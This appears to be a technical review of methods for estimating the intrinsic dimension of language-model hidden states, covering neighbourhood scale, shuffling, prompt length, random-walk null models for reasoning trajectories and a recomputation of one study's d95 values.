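- If $m \le k/2$, both neighbours have different final words. The estimate describes how the model arranges words relative to one another, which is the global regime.

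The switch begins at $m = k$, where there are $n = N/k$ distinct words, and ends at $n = 2N/k$. With 10,000 samples and $k = 128$, it runs from about 78 to about 156 words. At each scale, exactly one of the eleven datasets falls within the switch.

| Scale $k$ | Switch begins, distinct words | Switch ends, distinct words | Dataset within the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,000 nouns |
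| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 nouns |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 nouns |
| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 nouns |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 nouns |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 nouns |

The measurements followed this pattern without any fitted parameters. At every scale, datasets with few nouns had low estimates at all layers, datasets with many nouns had high ones, and one dataset moved from the low group in the early layers to the high group by the last layer. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against $k/m$, all six scales fell on nearly the same curve, with more scatter at the final layer.

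The derivation also explains the original comparison of word classes. The 10,000 preposition samples covered only 43 words, an average of 233 samples each. This is more than the scale of 128, so the preposition estimate was mostly local. The nouns had about four samples each, so their estimate was global. The original test therefore compared the effect of context on a preposition with the arrangement of thousands of nouns. With 400 samples per word, both estimates were local.

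Within the local regime, datasets with fewer nouns had higher estimates. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more samples of a word reveal more of the ways context can change it. The edge of each word's cloud may also contribute, because GRIDE estimates fall as neighbourhoods approach the edge of a cloud. With 50 nouns, each state shares its word's cloud with 199 others, and its 128 nearest neighbours make up almost two-thirds of them. With a single noun, the 128 nearest neighbours make up only 1.3% of the other states. This effect would depend on $k/m$, as the measured curve does.

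In the global regime, estimates rose with the number of nouns and then levelled off. Among a point's $k$ nearest neighbours, a fraction of at least $1-(m-1)/k$ must end in a different word from the point itself. At $k = 512$, this minimum is 99.4% with 2,500 nouns and 99.8% with 5,000, and the two datasets had almost identical estimates.

### Do states of the same word really cluster?

Counting alone guarantees only a minimum number of neighbours with different final words. The other neighbours might also have different words, and those with the same word might not be the closest. Osman and colleagues therefore measured what share of each state's $m-1$ nearest neighbours had the same final noun as that state. Perfect clustering by noun would give 1, and no clustering would give about $1/n$.

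In the early and middle layers, the share of neighbours with the same final word was close to 1 in every dataset where it could be measured. It fell in later layers, most of all in the datasets with many nouns, where it ended at around 0.2 to 0.4. With thousands of nouns, that is still hundreds of times the chance level, and the switch still came where the formula predicts. But a late-layer estimate that counts as local by the formula may already include many neighbours with other final words. The reason for this weaker clustering is not fully understood.

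The weakening can also create a misleading peak. Only the dataset within the switch had a second, sharp peak in the late layers, which Osman and colleagues attribute to the change from local to global neighbourhoods rather than to a new stage of processing. The broad peak in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the number of distinct final words does not explain it.

The switch came at the predicted place in all eight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The Levina-Bickel estimator gave the same pattern, as did a dataset that mixed several parts of speech. But all the text came from English Wikipedia, and much larger models remain untested.

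Ordinary text has no single value of $m$, because some words are far more common than others. If 400 of 10,000 sequences end in a comma, a scale of 128 stays within the comma's cloud. For a word that ends only three sequences, the same scale takes in almost entirely sequences that end in other words. A single estimate for a natural last-token cloud therefore mixes local and global neighbourhoods, and two corpora can give different estimates only because they contain different proportions of common words.

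### All the tokens of one text

In *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) built a separate cloud for each of 2,244 texts from the Pile. They kept the first 1,024 tokens of each text so that every cloud had the same number of points. They ran the texts through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B and estimated the dimension at every layer from each token's two nearest neighbours, as in TwoNN.

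They compared each text's dimension with the model's average loss on it. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so a high average means the model predicted the text poorly. Texts with higher loss had higher dimensions, especially around the layers where dimension peaked. The correlation was statistically significant at every layer of all three models except the last layer of Pythia. In OPT-6.7B, the rank correlation was 0.69 using the first and second neighbours, and 0.73 using the fourth and eighth.

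Viswanathan and colleagues trace a possible connection through the last layer of Llama:

1. The output matrix turns each final state into logits, which are scores for every word in the vocabulary. This is a linear step, and the logarithm of the dimension hardly changes its ranking of texts (the correlation between states and logits is 0.96).
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If $d$ words have scores that vary independently between 0 and 1 and all other words are impossible, the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, averages about $\ln d$. A higher dimension would then mean a less certain prediction.
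3. Averaged over many tokens, the entropy of a well-calibrated model's predictions is close to its loss.

The middle step is the weakest. In the real data, the correlation between the logarithm of the logits' dimension and the entropy was only 0.43, so the dimension accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in entropy. The argument also concerns the last layer, but the correlation with loss was strongest near the peak.

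Repetition could produce some of this correlation. When a phrase appears twice, the model can predict much of the second occurrence, which lowers the loss. The two occurrences may also have very similar states, and such close pairs lower a TwoNN estimate. The correlation became stronger when the estimates used more distant neighbours, so isolated pairs of near-duplicates can't explain all of it, but text with many repetitions could still affect estimates at larger scales.

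### Why shuffling has opposite effects

Viswanathan and colleagues also cut each text into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. They used 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 blocks, and with 1,024 every token moved independently. In the one text they examined at every block size, the peak in dimension grew as the blocks became smaller. On average over all 2,244 texts, the fully shuffled version also had a higher peak than the original.

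The shuffled text has the same tokens in the same numbers, so lexical variety cannot explain the increase. Around the peak, a token's first and second neighbours were at more similar distances from it in the shuffled text, and the angle between them was closer to 60 degrees, so the three points formed a more nearly equilateral triangle. A token's neighbours also changed more from one layer to the next. Yet the states pointed in more similar directions overall, so a high dimension estimate does not require vectors spread widely around the origin.

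Shuffling lowers the dimension of last-token clouds, however, as Cheng and colleagues found. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that the final tokens of shuffled texts share less meaning, which leaves less structure for the estimator to detect. They relate the higher dimension within a single shuffled text to its higher loss.

The two clouds also capture different kinds of variation. The last state of a coherent text can reflect its topic, its grammar and what is likely to come next, so last states can differ across texts in many ways. A sequence of 20 scrambled tokens provides much less of this information, so the last states may differ mainly in the final word and a rough topic. Within one coherent text, however, grammar and topic connect the tokens and make many of their states similar. Scrambling removes those connections, so the states can vary more independently.

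This explanation is plausible but untested. Viswanathan and colleagues visually compared both kinds of cloud using the same corpus, but they took the last tokens from 20-token sequences and the single-text clouds from 1,024-token texts. Using the final token of each 1,024-token text, before and after shuffling, would remove this difference in length.

### Sampling tokens from many texts

Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, used a random sample of tokens to track how training changes a model. Their procedure for most experiments was as follows:

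1. Draw 7,000 sequences from a dataset and compute the states of all their tokens, usually at the last layer.
2. Remove duplicate vectors and draw 60,000 of the remaining states.
3. For each state, find its 128 nearest neighbours and apply TwoNN to that neighbourhood alone.
4. Average the 60,000 local estimates.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa (trained it further) on 10,000 examples from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about travel and bookings. On new dialogues from the same collection, the local dimension fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Wikipedia and Reddit text, it changed by no more than about 0.1. When they fine-tuned on Reddit instead, the local dimension fell for Reddit text and hardly changed for the dialogues.

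The original and fine-tuned models process the same tokens in the same texts, so differences in vocabulary, length or position can't explain the fall. They could easily explain a difference between the dialogues and Wikipedia, however. A word that supplies only about 130 of the 60,000 states, or 0.2%, can fill a neighbourhood of 128. Common words can therefore have local neighbourhoods in Osman and colleagues' sense while rare words have global ones, and the proportions depend on the dataset.

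GPT-2 medium was a partial exception. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia, its estimated dimension fell for Wikipedia text but rose for the dialogues and Reddit. Fine-tuning therefore seems to lower the dimension of the training data fairly consistently, but it sometimes changes the dimension of other text too.

Ruppik and colleagues also followed the estimate during training. In small transformers that learned addition modulo 197, the estimate began to fall when accuracy on unseen sums began to rise. In runs that never generalised, it rose and then stayed mostly flat. In a model for recognising emotions in dialogue, it fell from 9.94 to 7.25 after one pass over the data and then rose to about 8, while the loss on unseen data increased. The estimate followed the same pattern on training and unseen data, so it could be used to detect overfitting without a separate labelled set.

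Ruppik and colleagues found that the average dimension estimate was reasonably stable when they changed the number of sequences or tokens, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate moved the estimates by more than 1. They recommend comparing a model's estimate with its own starting value and advise against comparing absolute values between architectures.

### First tokens and position

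In a model whose tokens cannot attend to later ones, the first token's state depends only on that token. Texts that begin with the same token therefore have identical first states at every layer, and if the software puts the same start marker before every text, all the first states are identical. A random sample of tokens may contain many of these duplicates, and TwoNN fails on identical states. Removing duplicates, as Ruppik and colleagues do, solves this problem. First tokens also often have very large activations, so even one remaining copy can distort linear measures.

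At later positions, positional information seems to occupy few directions. Song and Zhong found that, in several popular models, the average states for successive positions form a continuous, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral. This curve is nearly orthogonal to the differences between texts. In the small transformer studied in *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023), the position signal occupies all 128 dimensions at the input but only three dominant ones after the encoding layers.

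A few extra directions would make little difference to a d95 of several hundred. They could matter more to a nearest-neighbour estimate for a single text, because a strong position signal makes nearby tokens in the text more likely to be neighbours in the cloud. These findings describe only the position component itself. Subtracting $\mathrm{pos}_t$ from every state and repeating the estimate would directly measure how much it contributes to published estimates.

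### Prompt length

When a cloud is made from one text, a longer text gives more points, so length and sample size change together. Viswanathan and colleagues avoided this by cutting every text to 1,024 tokens. In a last-token cloud, longer texts don't change the number of points, but each state can reflect more context.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, measured this effect in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 samples of web text. When they gave the model more of the preceding text, the eigenvalues of the last-token cloud fell more slowly, so the variance was spread over more directions. They estimated the dimension by counting the components whose relative eigenvalue was above a threshold, which they varied from 0.002 to 0.25. The count depended on the threshold, but at every threshold it rose roughly in proportion to the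 fall in the model's loss.

This matches the direction of the shuffling effect in last-token clouds. More usable context improves prediction and raises the dimension, while scrambling the context worsens prediction and lowers the dimension. But within a single text, better prediction goes with a lower dimension. Anyone who claims that "lower dimension means better prediction" therefore needs to specify the cloud.

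The size of the effect may also depend on the estimator and the layer. Cheng and colleagues' GRIDE profiles hardly changed between 20 and 128 tokens, whereas Shi and colleagues used a linear count at the last layer only.

Longer prompts don't always raise the dimension of a last-token cloud. When Joshi and colleagues lengthened prompts by adding solved examples before the question, the dimension of the last layer's MLP output generally fell across their 28 models. In a separate test with up to 50 arithmetic examples, more examples usually improved the accuracy of Pythia models and lowered their last-layer dimension, although the 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception.

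The content of the added text probably explains the difference. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, each web text supplied its own context, which gave the final states more ways to differ. Solved examples show the model what kind of answer to give, so they can make the likely continuations of different prompts more similar. Matching the number of tokens in two sets of prompts would not remove this effect.

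### Chat templates

Prompts for chat models follow a template that wraps each message in special tokens and labels it with a role, such as user or assistant (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To request a reply, the software ends the prompt with the tokens that open the assistant's turn, so the last token is the same for every question.

Anderson used this setting for both Llama models, so the clouds behind the global d95 and most of the Levina-Bickel estimates contain a single closing token in thousands of different contexts. In Osman and colleagues' notation, $n$ is 1 and $m$ equals $N$, so a neighbour-based estimate is local at every scale. Differences between legal and mathematical prompts therefore cannot come from the variety of final words, although that variety did explain the differences between nouns and prepositions.

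The shared ending also leaves position uncontrolled, because prompts of different lengths put the closing token at different positions. At the final layer, the closing token's state is also used to predict the first word of the reply. If most replies to maths problems begin in one of a few ways, while replies to legal questions begin in many, the clouds could differ for that reason alone. Recording the state at the last word of the question as well would help separate the content of the prompt from the opening of the reply, but those words would vary between prompts and need matching.

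Joshi and colleagues' multiple-choice prompts also all end the same way, so their estimates, like Anderson's Levina-Bickel estimates, describe how context changes the state of one repeated token. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary text, where the final word varies, so their estimates also include differences between final words. Similar estimates from these studies therefore do not mean that the clouds have similar structure.

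## Measurements along trajectories while a model computes or reasons

The states in a token or layer trajectory are ordered, unlike those in a cloud with one state per text, and consecutive states are often similar. This similarity alone can produce a low dimension estimate. For example, a random walk through thousands of dimensions has a d95 of only 12, meaning that 12 principal components capture 95% of its variance.

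### What order does to an estimator

The estimators ignore the order of the states, but order still matters because the model computes each state from much the same text as the one before. This overlap affects which states lie close together.

The limit on rank described earlier also applies to trajectories. For $T$ states, d95 cannot exceed 95% of $T-1$, rounded up. This limit is 22 for 24 layers, 28 for 30 generated tokens and 486 for 512 tokens. A model that writes shorter answers may get a lower d95 for that reason alone.

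Nearest-neighbour estimators have no such ceiling, but a state's nearest neighbours may be the states just before and after it in time. If the two states closest to state 100 are states 99 and 101, TwoNN compares the lengths of two consecutive steps. If these lengths vary independently with a standard deviation of 10%, their logarithms differ by about 0.113 on average, and the averaging formula gives a dimension of $1/0.113$, or about 9. If the lengths vary by only 5%, it gives about 18. These values reflect how regular the steps are and would be the same for any hidden width. One safeguard is to skip all neighbours within, say, 50 tokens of each state and see whether the estimate changes.

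### A random walk has a d95 of 12

The simplest null model for a trajectory is a random walk, in which every step has length 1 and a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular. We can use this to find the principal components of a walk with states $x_t = \xi_1 + \dots + \xi_t$, where $\xi_i$ is the $i$-th step.

Weight the states by a wave that makes $k$ half-swings over the walk, $w_t = \cos(\pi k t/T)$. The weights add up to zero, so centring makes no difference. The weighted sum of the states is

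$$\sum_t w_t x_t = \sum_s \xi_s \sum_{t\ge s} w_t \approx -\frac{T}{\pi k}\sum_s \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi k s}{T}\Big)\,\xi_s.$$

Since the steps are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of this sum is $(T/\pi k)^2$ times $T/2$. The squared length of the weights is also $T/2$, and dividing by it gives the squared singular value:

$$\sigma_k^2 \approx \frac{T^2}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

Waves with different $k$ give perpendicular sums, so each wave corresponds to its own principal component. The sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so component $k$ holds a share of the variance equal to

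$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

In a high-dimensional random walk, the first principal component holds 61% of the variance, the first two hold 76%, and 12 are enough for 95% (d95 = 12). Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this result in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* and checked it on a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The formula doesn't include the number of steps or the width, so doubling the hidden width would leave d95 at 12. Very short walks differ slightly, with a d95 of 11 for 30 states.

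The proof assumes many more dimensions than steps, so it does not cover an answer of 15,000 tokens in a model of width 4,096. The count of 12 should still hold approximately for long answers, as long as the steps vary in many directions, because it only requires the few dozen largest weighted sums to be nearly perpendicular.

A steady drift can lower a walk's d95 further. If every step also includes a fixed push one-fifth as long as its random part, a walk of 512 states has a d95 of 1, because the push soon carries the walk farther than the random parts do. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the weights of image-recognition networks during training had a spectrum much like that of a walk with drift.

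Plots of such walks can also look meaningful. Along component $k$, the walk follows a cosine with $k$ half-swings, so plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arch, even though every step is random. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, warn more generally that simple pictures from dimensionality reduction can mislead. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, cited the random-walk result as a reason for care when they plotted how small transformers changed during training. They also placed two known prediction algorithms in the same plot to see which one each model approached, instead of interpreting the shape of the curve alone.

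Neighbour-based estimates are lower still. Two states $m$ steps apart are $\sqrt m$ apart in distance, since perpendicular steps add like the sides of a right-angled triangle. A ball of radius $r$ around a state therefore contains about $2r^2$ other states, and growth in proportion to $r^2$ means a dimension of 2. For the Levina-Bickel estimator with $k=20$, the neighbours are the ten states before and the ten after, at distances $\sqrt1, \sqrt1, \sqrt2, \sqrt2$ and so on up to $\sqrt{10}$. The formula then gives

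$$\hat d = \frac{19}{\sum_{m=1}^{9}\ln(10/m)} = \frac{19}{7.92} \approx 2.4.$$

TwoNN is the exception, and its estimate for the same walk can be very high. It uses only the distances from each state to the two adjacent states, which are almost equal.

### Independent draws zigzag

The opposite null model has no memory. Each state is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which we can centre on the origin. If $V$ is the average squared length of a state, the average dot product of two successive steps is

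$$\mathbb E\big[(x_2-x_1)\cdot(x_3-x_2)\big] = -\mathbb E\big[x_2\cdot x_2\big] = -V,$$

because the products of different states average zero. Each step has an average squared length of $2V$, so the cosine between successive steps is about $-0.5$. The path zigzags because a draw that lands far out in some direction is usually followed by one that doesn't.

When the states of a trajectory are in random order, the average turning angle is exactly 120 degrees, in any number of dimensions. Three successive states form a triangle, and the path turns at the middle state by 180 degrees minus the triangle's angle there. The three angles add up to 180 degrees and each state is equally likely to come in the middle, so the average angle is 60 degrees and the average turn is 120. Shuffling the states of any trajectory therefore gives the same average.

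Real sequences can fall between these extremes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk with a pull towards a centre:

$$x_t = (1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1} + \xi_t.$$

This process is the random walk when $\alpha=0$ and gives independent draws when $\alpha=1$. Once it has settled, the average dot product is $(1-\alpha)V$ between states one step apart and $(1-\alpha)^2V$ between states two steps apart. A step has an average squared length of $2\alpha V$, and successive steps have an average dot product of $-\alpha^2V$. The cosine between successive steps is therefore $-\alpha/2$.

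The spectrum of this process also gives an approximate d95. The values below are for 512 states in a space with far more than 512 dimensions.

| Pull $\alpha$ | Cosine between successive steps | d95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random walk) | 0 | 12 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | 30 |
| 0.1 | −0.05 | 200 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 440 |
| 1 (independent draws) | −0.5 | 486 |

The noise in every row has no preferred direction, but d95 ranges from 12 to almost the ceiling. d95 is most sensitive to the pull where the cosine hardly changes. For example, a 1% pull more than doubles d95 but would be hard to detect from the angles between steps.

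A low d95 is therefore surprising only alongside other evidence. If a trajectory of 512 states has a d95 of 20 and the cosines between consecutive steps are near zero, a slow random walk could explain it. The same d95 would be surprising if the cosines were near $-0.5$. The states would then have to come from a distribution with few substantial directions, because independent draws from a high-dimensional cloud would give a d95 of several hundred.

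A cosine of $-0.5$ may arise simply because the model is predicting different words. For example, its states may move between distant regions as it writes "the", then a noun, then a comma. A cosine well below $-0.5$ would require the states to alternate, as they do in the equation above when $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2 and each state tends to overshoot the centre.

### States recorded while a model writes

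*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* applies the Levina-Bickel estimator, with $k=20$, to states pooled from 50 answers to grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K. Each answer is at most 30 tokens long. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the estimate is lower in the middle layers than in the outer ones, and four other models show the same qualitative pattern. The paper interprets this dip as a sign that the middle layers turn words into compact, reusable rules.

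This is the opposite of the hump that most surveys of last-token clouds found, possibly because of the choice of states. Each state has at most 29 other states from its own answer, so its 20 neighbours can all come from that answer or from many answers. If they all come from the same answer, they cover more than two-thirds of it, and even a random walk would give an estimate between 2 and 3. Neighbours from other answers would usually raise the estimate.

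Suppose states cluster by question in the middle layers, but by the current word in early layers and the next word in late ones. The estimated dimension would then dip in the middle even if each answer's path were equally complex at every layer. Osman and colleagues found a similar switch between local and global neighbourhoods, involving nouns rather than answers. Reporting the share of neighbours from the same answer at each layer would test this explanation.

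Two other results support the paper's conclusion about rules more strongly than the dimension estimate does. Classifiers trained to recognise patterns such as ABBA in one set of words worked best on a different set when they used updates from the middle layers. The attention heads that the paper identifies with combining information are concentrated in those layers, and removing them reduced accuracy on GSM8K more than removing heads at random.

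Ma and colleagues avoided mixing answers by measuring each trajectory separately. They gave questions from the "Other" category of MMLU to models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and let each model write up to 15,000 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.7. They applied TLE to the trajectory at each layer. This estimator uses the distances from each state to its 20 nearest neighbours and the distances among those neighbours. They then averaged the local estimates. The averages fell with depth, often to below ten at the final layer.

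They also centred each trajectory separately, which does not affect the dimension estimates because subtracting the same vector from every state leaves the distances between states unchanged. It affects only the information volume, a measure of spread that they combine with dimension in their diagnostic score.

Estimates below ten would not be surprising if successive states move slowly along a path, rather than being independent draws from a cloud with hundreds of dimensions. The Levina-Bickel estimator gives only 2.4 for a random walk with the same number of neighbours. TLE may give a somewhat different value for the walk, which a simulation could easily determine. Repetition could lower the estimates further, because a model that writes thousands of tokens may reuse phrases or get stuck in a loop, and the repeated passages would supply many close neighbours.

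Ma and colleagues contrast these low values with estimates for the models' vocabulary vectors, which are close to the hidden width. But some of the contrast may come from comparing a path with the vocabulary, which is an unordered set of distinct items.

One of their controls could not have worked as described. They shuffled the order of the states within each trajectory, recomputed the dimension and the information volume, and report that their controls did not reproduce the compact manifolds. But both formulas give the same result whatever order the states are in. If the numbers did change, the procedure must have altered something else, for example by shuffling the words before running them through the model. Their other controls, which used weakly structured prompts or shortened trajectories, are more informative because they change the set of states.

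A similar problem affects their experiment on variety. They added 13 types of question one at a time and found that the dimension rose, but more slowly in models whose vocabulary vectors had a higher dimension. However, they define the dimension for each prompt separately and then combine the values. If they average them, differences between questions would not enter the calculation, and a new type of question could raise the result only if its own trajectories had higher estimates.

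In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both principal component analysis and TwoNN to estimate the dimension of hidden states during reasoning. They recorded the state of the last token after each reasoning step and pooled the states from many answers, in models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fewer than 128 principal components, about 3% of the hidden width, explained most of the variance, and the TwoNN estimates were far below the hidden width at every layer.

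The claim that 128 components hold "most of the variance" is consistent with clouds that have very different spectra. In the $1/k$ spectrum from earlier, the first 128 of 4,096 components hold 61% of the variance, but d95 is 2,626. In a random walk, 128 components hold more than 99%. A TwoNN estimate far below the hidden width is unsurprising, because TwoNN underestimates the dimension of any high-dimensional cloud with a realistic number of points.

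Lv and colleagues also measured faithful and unfaithful reasoning separately and found that the variance was concentrated differently in the two sets. They call reasoning "faithful" if its written steps are valid, rest on the evidence and agree with the answer. The unfaithful examples came from RFEval, a benchmark of 7,186 problems paired with deliberately flawed reasoning. When they extracted states to train a model of the geometry, the faithful texts contained only the original problem, while the unfaithful ones also contained a hint or a false answer. A difference between such sets could come from the added text rather than the quality of the reasoning. Adding text of the same length and style to both sets, with a flaw in only one, would separate these two effects.

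The method they built from this analysis ranked good reasoning above bad more reliably than most of the alternatives they tested. However, its score uses the uncertainty of the final state in a learned map of the hidden states and changes in the model's confidence, neither of which is a dimension estimate.

### States recorded from layer to layer

Sarfati and colleagues collected their layer trajectories by cutting Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks and running between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium. The random-walk result doesn't apply to their figure of 256 dimensions, because the states at one layer have no order and they based the figure on prediction rather than variance.

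The trajectories formed a bundle around a common path. Sarfati and colleagues estimated a chunk's position several layers later by rotating and stretching its current position the way the bundle as a whole rotates and stretches between those layers. A linear classifier trained to distinguish these estimates from the true positions was right only 46% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

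The errors in individual positions were close to Gaussian, with about the same variance in every direction, and this variance grew by about 20% per layer. The description of a 256-dimensional manifold is therefore somewhat loose. If the errors spread evenly over all 1,024 dimensions, the states do not lie strictly within 256 of them, even if the model's predictions mostly depend on those.

Their null models show which features of the paths come from training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the trajectories were straight and nearly parallel, so a straight path does not require training. When only the last 12 layers had random weights, the states spread out around their layer-12 positions instead of travelling further. In the trained model, random token sequences followed a path close to that of real text, so a common path is weak evidence that a model is processing meaning. A linear classifier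 could still separate the random sequences from real text at every layer.

Larger models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, followed the same general pattern. The last layer did not fit the pattern in Mistral and two small Llama 3.2 models, and Sarfati and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may be the cause. Another possible cause is that Hugging Face's last hidden state includes the final normalisation.

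Pandey and colleagues measured the shape of individual trajectories across layers but did not estimate their dimension. They used 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens, 30 in each of five families, and in most cases averaged the states of all tokens at each layer. The resulting paths have 13 points in GPT-2 small, 23 in TinyLlama and 29 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The average turning angle was between 41 and 48 degrees for prompts that required multi-step reasoning, and between 15 and 18 degrees for small variations in wording. Pandey and colleagues suggest that the angle reflects how much computation a prompt requires. All these angles are far below the 90 degrees of a random walk and the 120 degrees of independent draws, so successive updates must share a direction, and even the most curved paths are fairly straight. If each update consisted of one fixed vector plus a perpendicular random part, the fixed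 vector would have to be about 1.4 times as long as the random part to give an angle of 48 degrees, and about 5 times as long to give 15 degrees.

In one control, they shuffled the layers before measuring the paths. By the triangle argument, the average turn after shuffling is 120 degrees for any set of states, so shuffling would remove the smoothness of any path. The control shows that neighbouring layers have similar states, which we would expect anyway because each layer adds an update to the state it receives.

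The control with random weights is more informative. In untrained models, the angles for different families of prompts differed by less than 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), so the larger differences in trained models depend on training. Those differences could still reflect something other than reasoning, because the families differ in wording, and a longer prompt means averaging over more tokens, which could change the angle by itself.

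Pandey and colleagues also report that the two meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", move apart with depth. By the last layer of GPT-2, the distance between them was 5.6 times the initial distance. But the figure's caption gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", so this result needs checking against real hidden states.

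## A case recomputed: a reported fall in d95 from 501 to 274 between two Llama models

Anderson compared Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and found that the global d95 of legal prompts fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger. For maths problems it was 501 in both. Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning in some subjects rather than improving it uniformly, and that legal reasoning "crystallizes" into a compact, orderly form. We can work out the local d95 in each condition from the published ratios, and the results suggest that several measurements stopped at a limit in the software.

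### What the study measured

The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a hidden width of 4,096, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with a width of 8,192. Both worked through the same four sets of prompts:

- 7,473 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K
- 5,000 US Supreme Court opinions, which the model had to sort into 14 issue areas
- 500 graduate-level science questions from GPQA
- 164 programming tasks from HumanEval

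The models always chose the most probable next token and wrote at most 512 tokens.

Global d95 uses only the final-layer state of each prompt's last token, so the fall from 501 to 274 describes a change in how those states vary across 5,000 legal prompts before either model writes any legal reasoning. Anderson interprets it as the larger model "compressing the space of possible reasoning pathways", but the measurement doesn't include those pathways. The larger model might, for example, separate opinions by issue area more clearly. That would put more of the variance into the 13 or fewer directions that separate the 14 areas and so lower d95, even if the answers that followed were as varied as the smaller model's.

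The state at this position also depends on the instructions in the prompt. *Intention Collapse* records the same position in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 GSM8K problems. Instructing the model to reason step by step, instead of giving only a final answer, raised the entropy of its first-token prediction from 1.57 to 4.53 bits on the same problems. Anderson requested different answer formats in different subjects, so some of the differences between subjects may come from the instructions.

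The study also applied the Levina-Bickel estimator, with $k=10$, to a random subsample of the starting states and took the median of the local estimates. All eight combinations of subject and model gave values between about 15 and 25. These values showed no drop comparable to the fall in d95, but the estimator tends to compress differences between high-dimensional point clouds.

### Recovering the local values

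Anderson measures tangling as global d95 divided by local d95, which is the median over individual answers. Dividing global d95 by the published ratio therefore recovers local d95.

| Subject and model | Prompts | Global d95 | Global-to-local ratio | Local d95, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 8B | 5,000 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Law, 70B | 5,000 | 274 | 0.98 | 278 |
| Maths, 8B | 7,473 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
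| Maths, 70B | 7,473 | 501 | 9.82 | 51 |
| Science, 8B | 500 | 237 | 4.65 | 51 |
| Science, 70B | 500 | 235 | 1.03 | 228 |
| Code, 8B | 164 | 115 | 1.12 | 103 |
| Code, 70B | 164 | 92 | 1.10 | 84 |

Rounding leaves little room for error in the four values of 51. A ratio of 9.82 could stand for anything from 9.815 to 9.825, which puts local d95 between 50.99 and 51.04. The other values are approximate. (For law at 70B, the calculation uses the more precise ratio of 0.985 from the paper's discussion.)

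In law, the ratio of global to local d95 fell by a factor of ten, which Anderson describes as the manifold being completely unrolled. The fall in global d95 accounts for a factor of only 1.8, and the remaining factor of 5.5 comes from a rise in local d95 from 51 to 278. Taken literally, this rise means that a single legal answer varies in more than five times as many directions in the larger model, which is hard to reconcile with compression. In science, global d95 barely changed, so almost all of the fall in the ratio comes from the rise in local d95.

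### Why 501 and 51 look like ceilings

Global d95 is exactly 501 in three of the eight conditions, and local d95 is 51 in four. The three point clouds with a global d95 of 501 come from two unrelated subjects, two prompt counts and two models, one with twice the hidden width of the other. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, found that the number of components holding 99% of the variance grew in proportion to hidden width across Pythia models, while TwoNN estimates stayed near ten. So it would be surprising if the maths prompts needed exactly 501 components at both widths.

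Both numbers are also one more than a round number, which is what the error with NumPy's search function described earlier would produce in a program that computes only 500 or 50 components. scikit-learn's *PCA*, a standard Python tool, allows such a limit, and the shares of variance it reports are guaranteed to add up to 1 only if the user keeps all the components. A user might set a limit for speed, because scikit-learn switches to a faster approximate method when asked for relatively few components of a large matrix. Anderson reduced the starting states to 50 components before looking for clusters, so a setting of 50 existed elsewhere in the analysis.

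A limit of 500 is consistent with all the other global values. For 500 science prompts or 164 programming tasks, 500 components cover the whole spectrum, so the limit would have no effect. The legal prompts at 70B reach 95% at component 274, well before the limit.

A limit of 50 on the local values can't have applied to law and science at 70B or to code in either model, since those four values are well above 51. The limit must have been absent or much higher in those cases. Anderson describes redoing the legal study on a new dataset after a pilot with the 8B model, so the work took place in more than one round, but he doesn't say whether the settings changed between rounds.

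The number of points is a poor alternative explanation. The limit it places on rank would cap d95 at 501 only for a cloud of exactly 528 prompts, and at 51 only for an answer with exactly 54 states. Even then, d95 would reach the cap only if the variance were spread almost evenly.

This is only an inference from arithmetic, since three clouds could in principle all cross 95% at component 501. Anderson reports no limit on the number of components and had not released the code when the paper appeared in January 2026. Anderson promised to release it on acceptance and offered materials to qualified researchers on request until then.

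Results from another study make a ceiling more plausible. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that 181 components explained 70% of the variance in final-layer states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,093 explained 90%, so the first 500 explained between 70% and 90%. However, those states came from words in varied sentences, and states from the last tokens of prompts that share a template may need fewer components.

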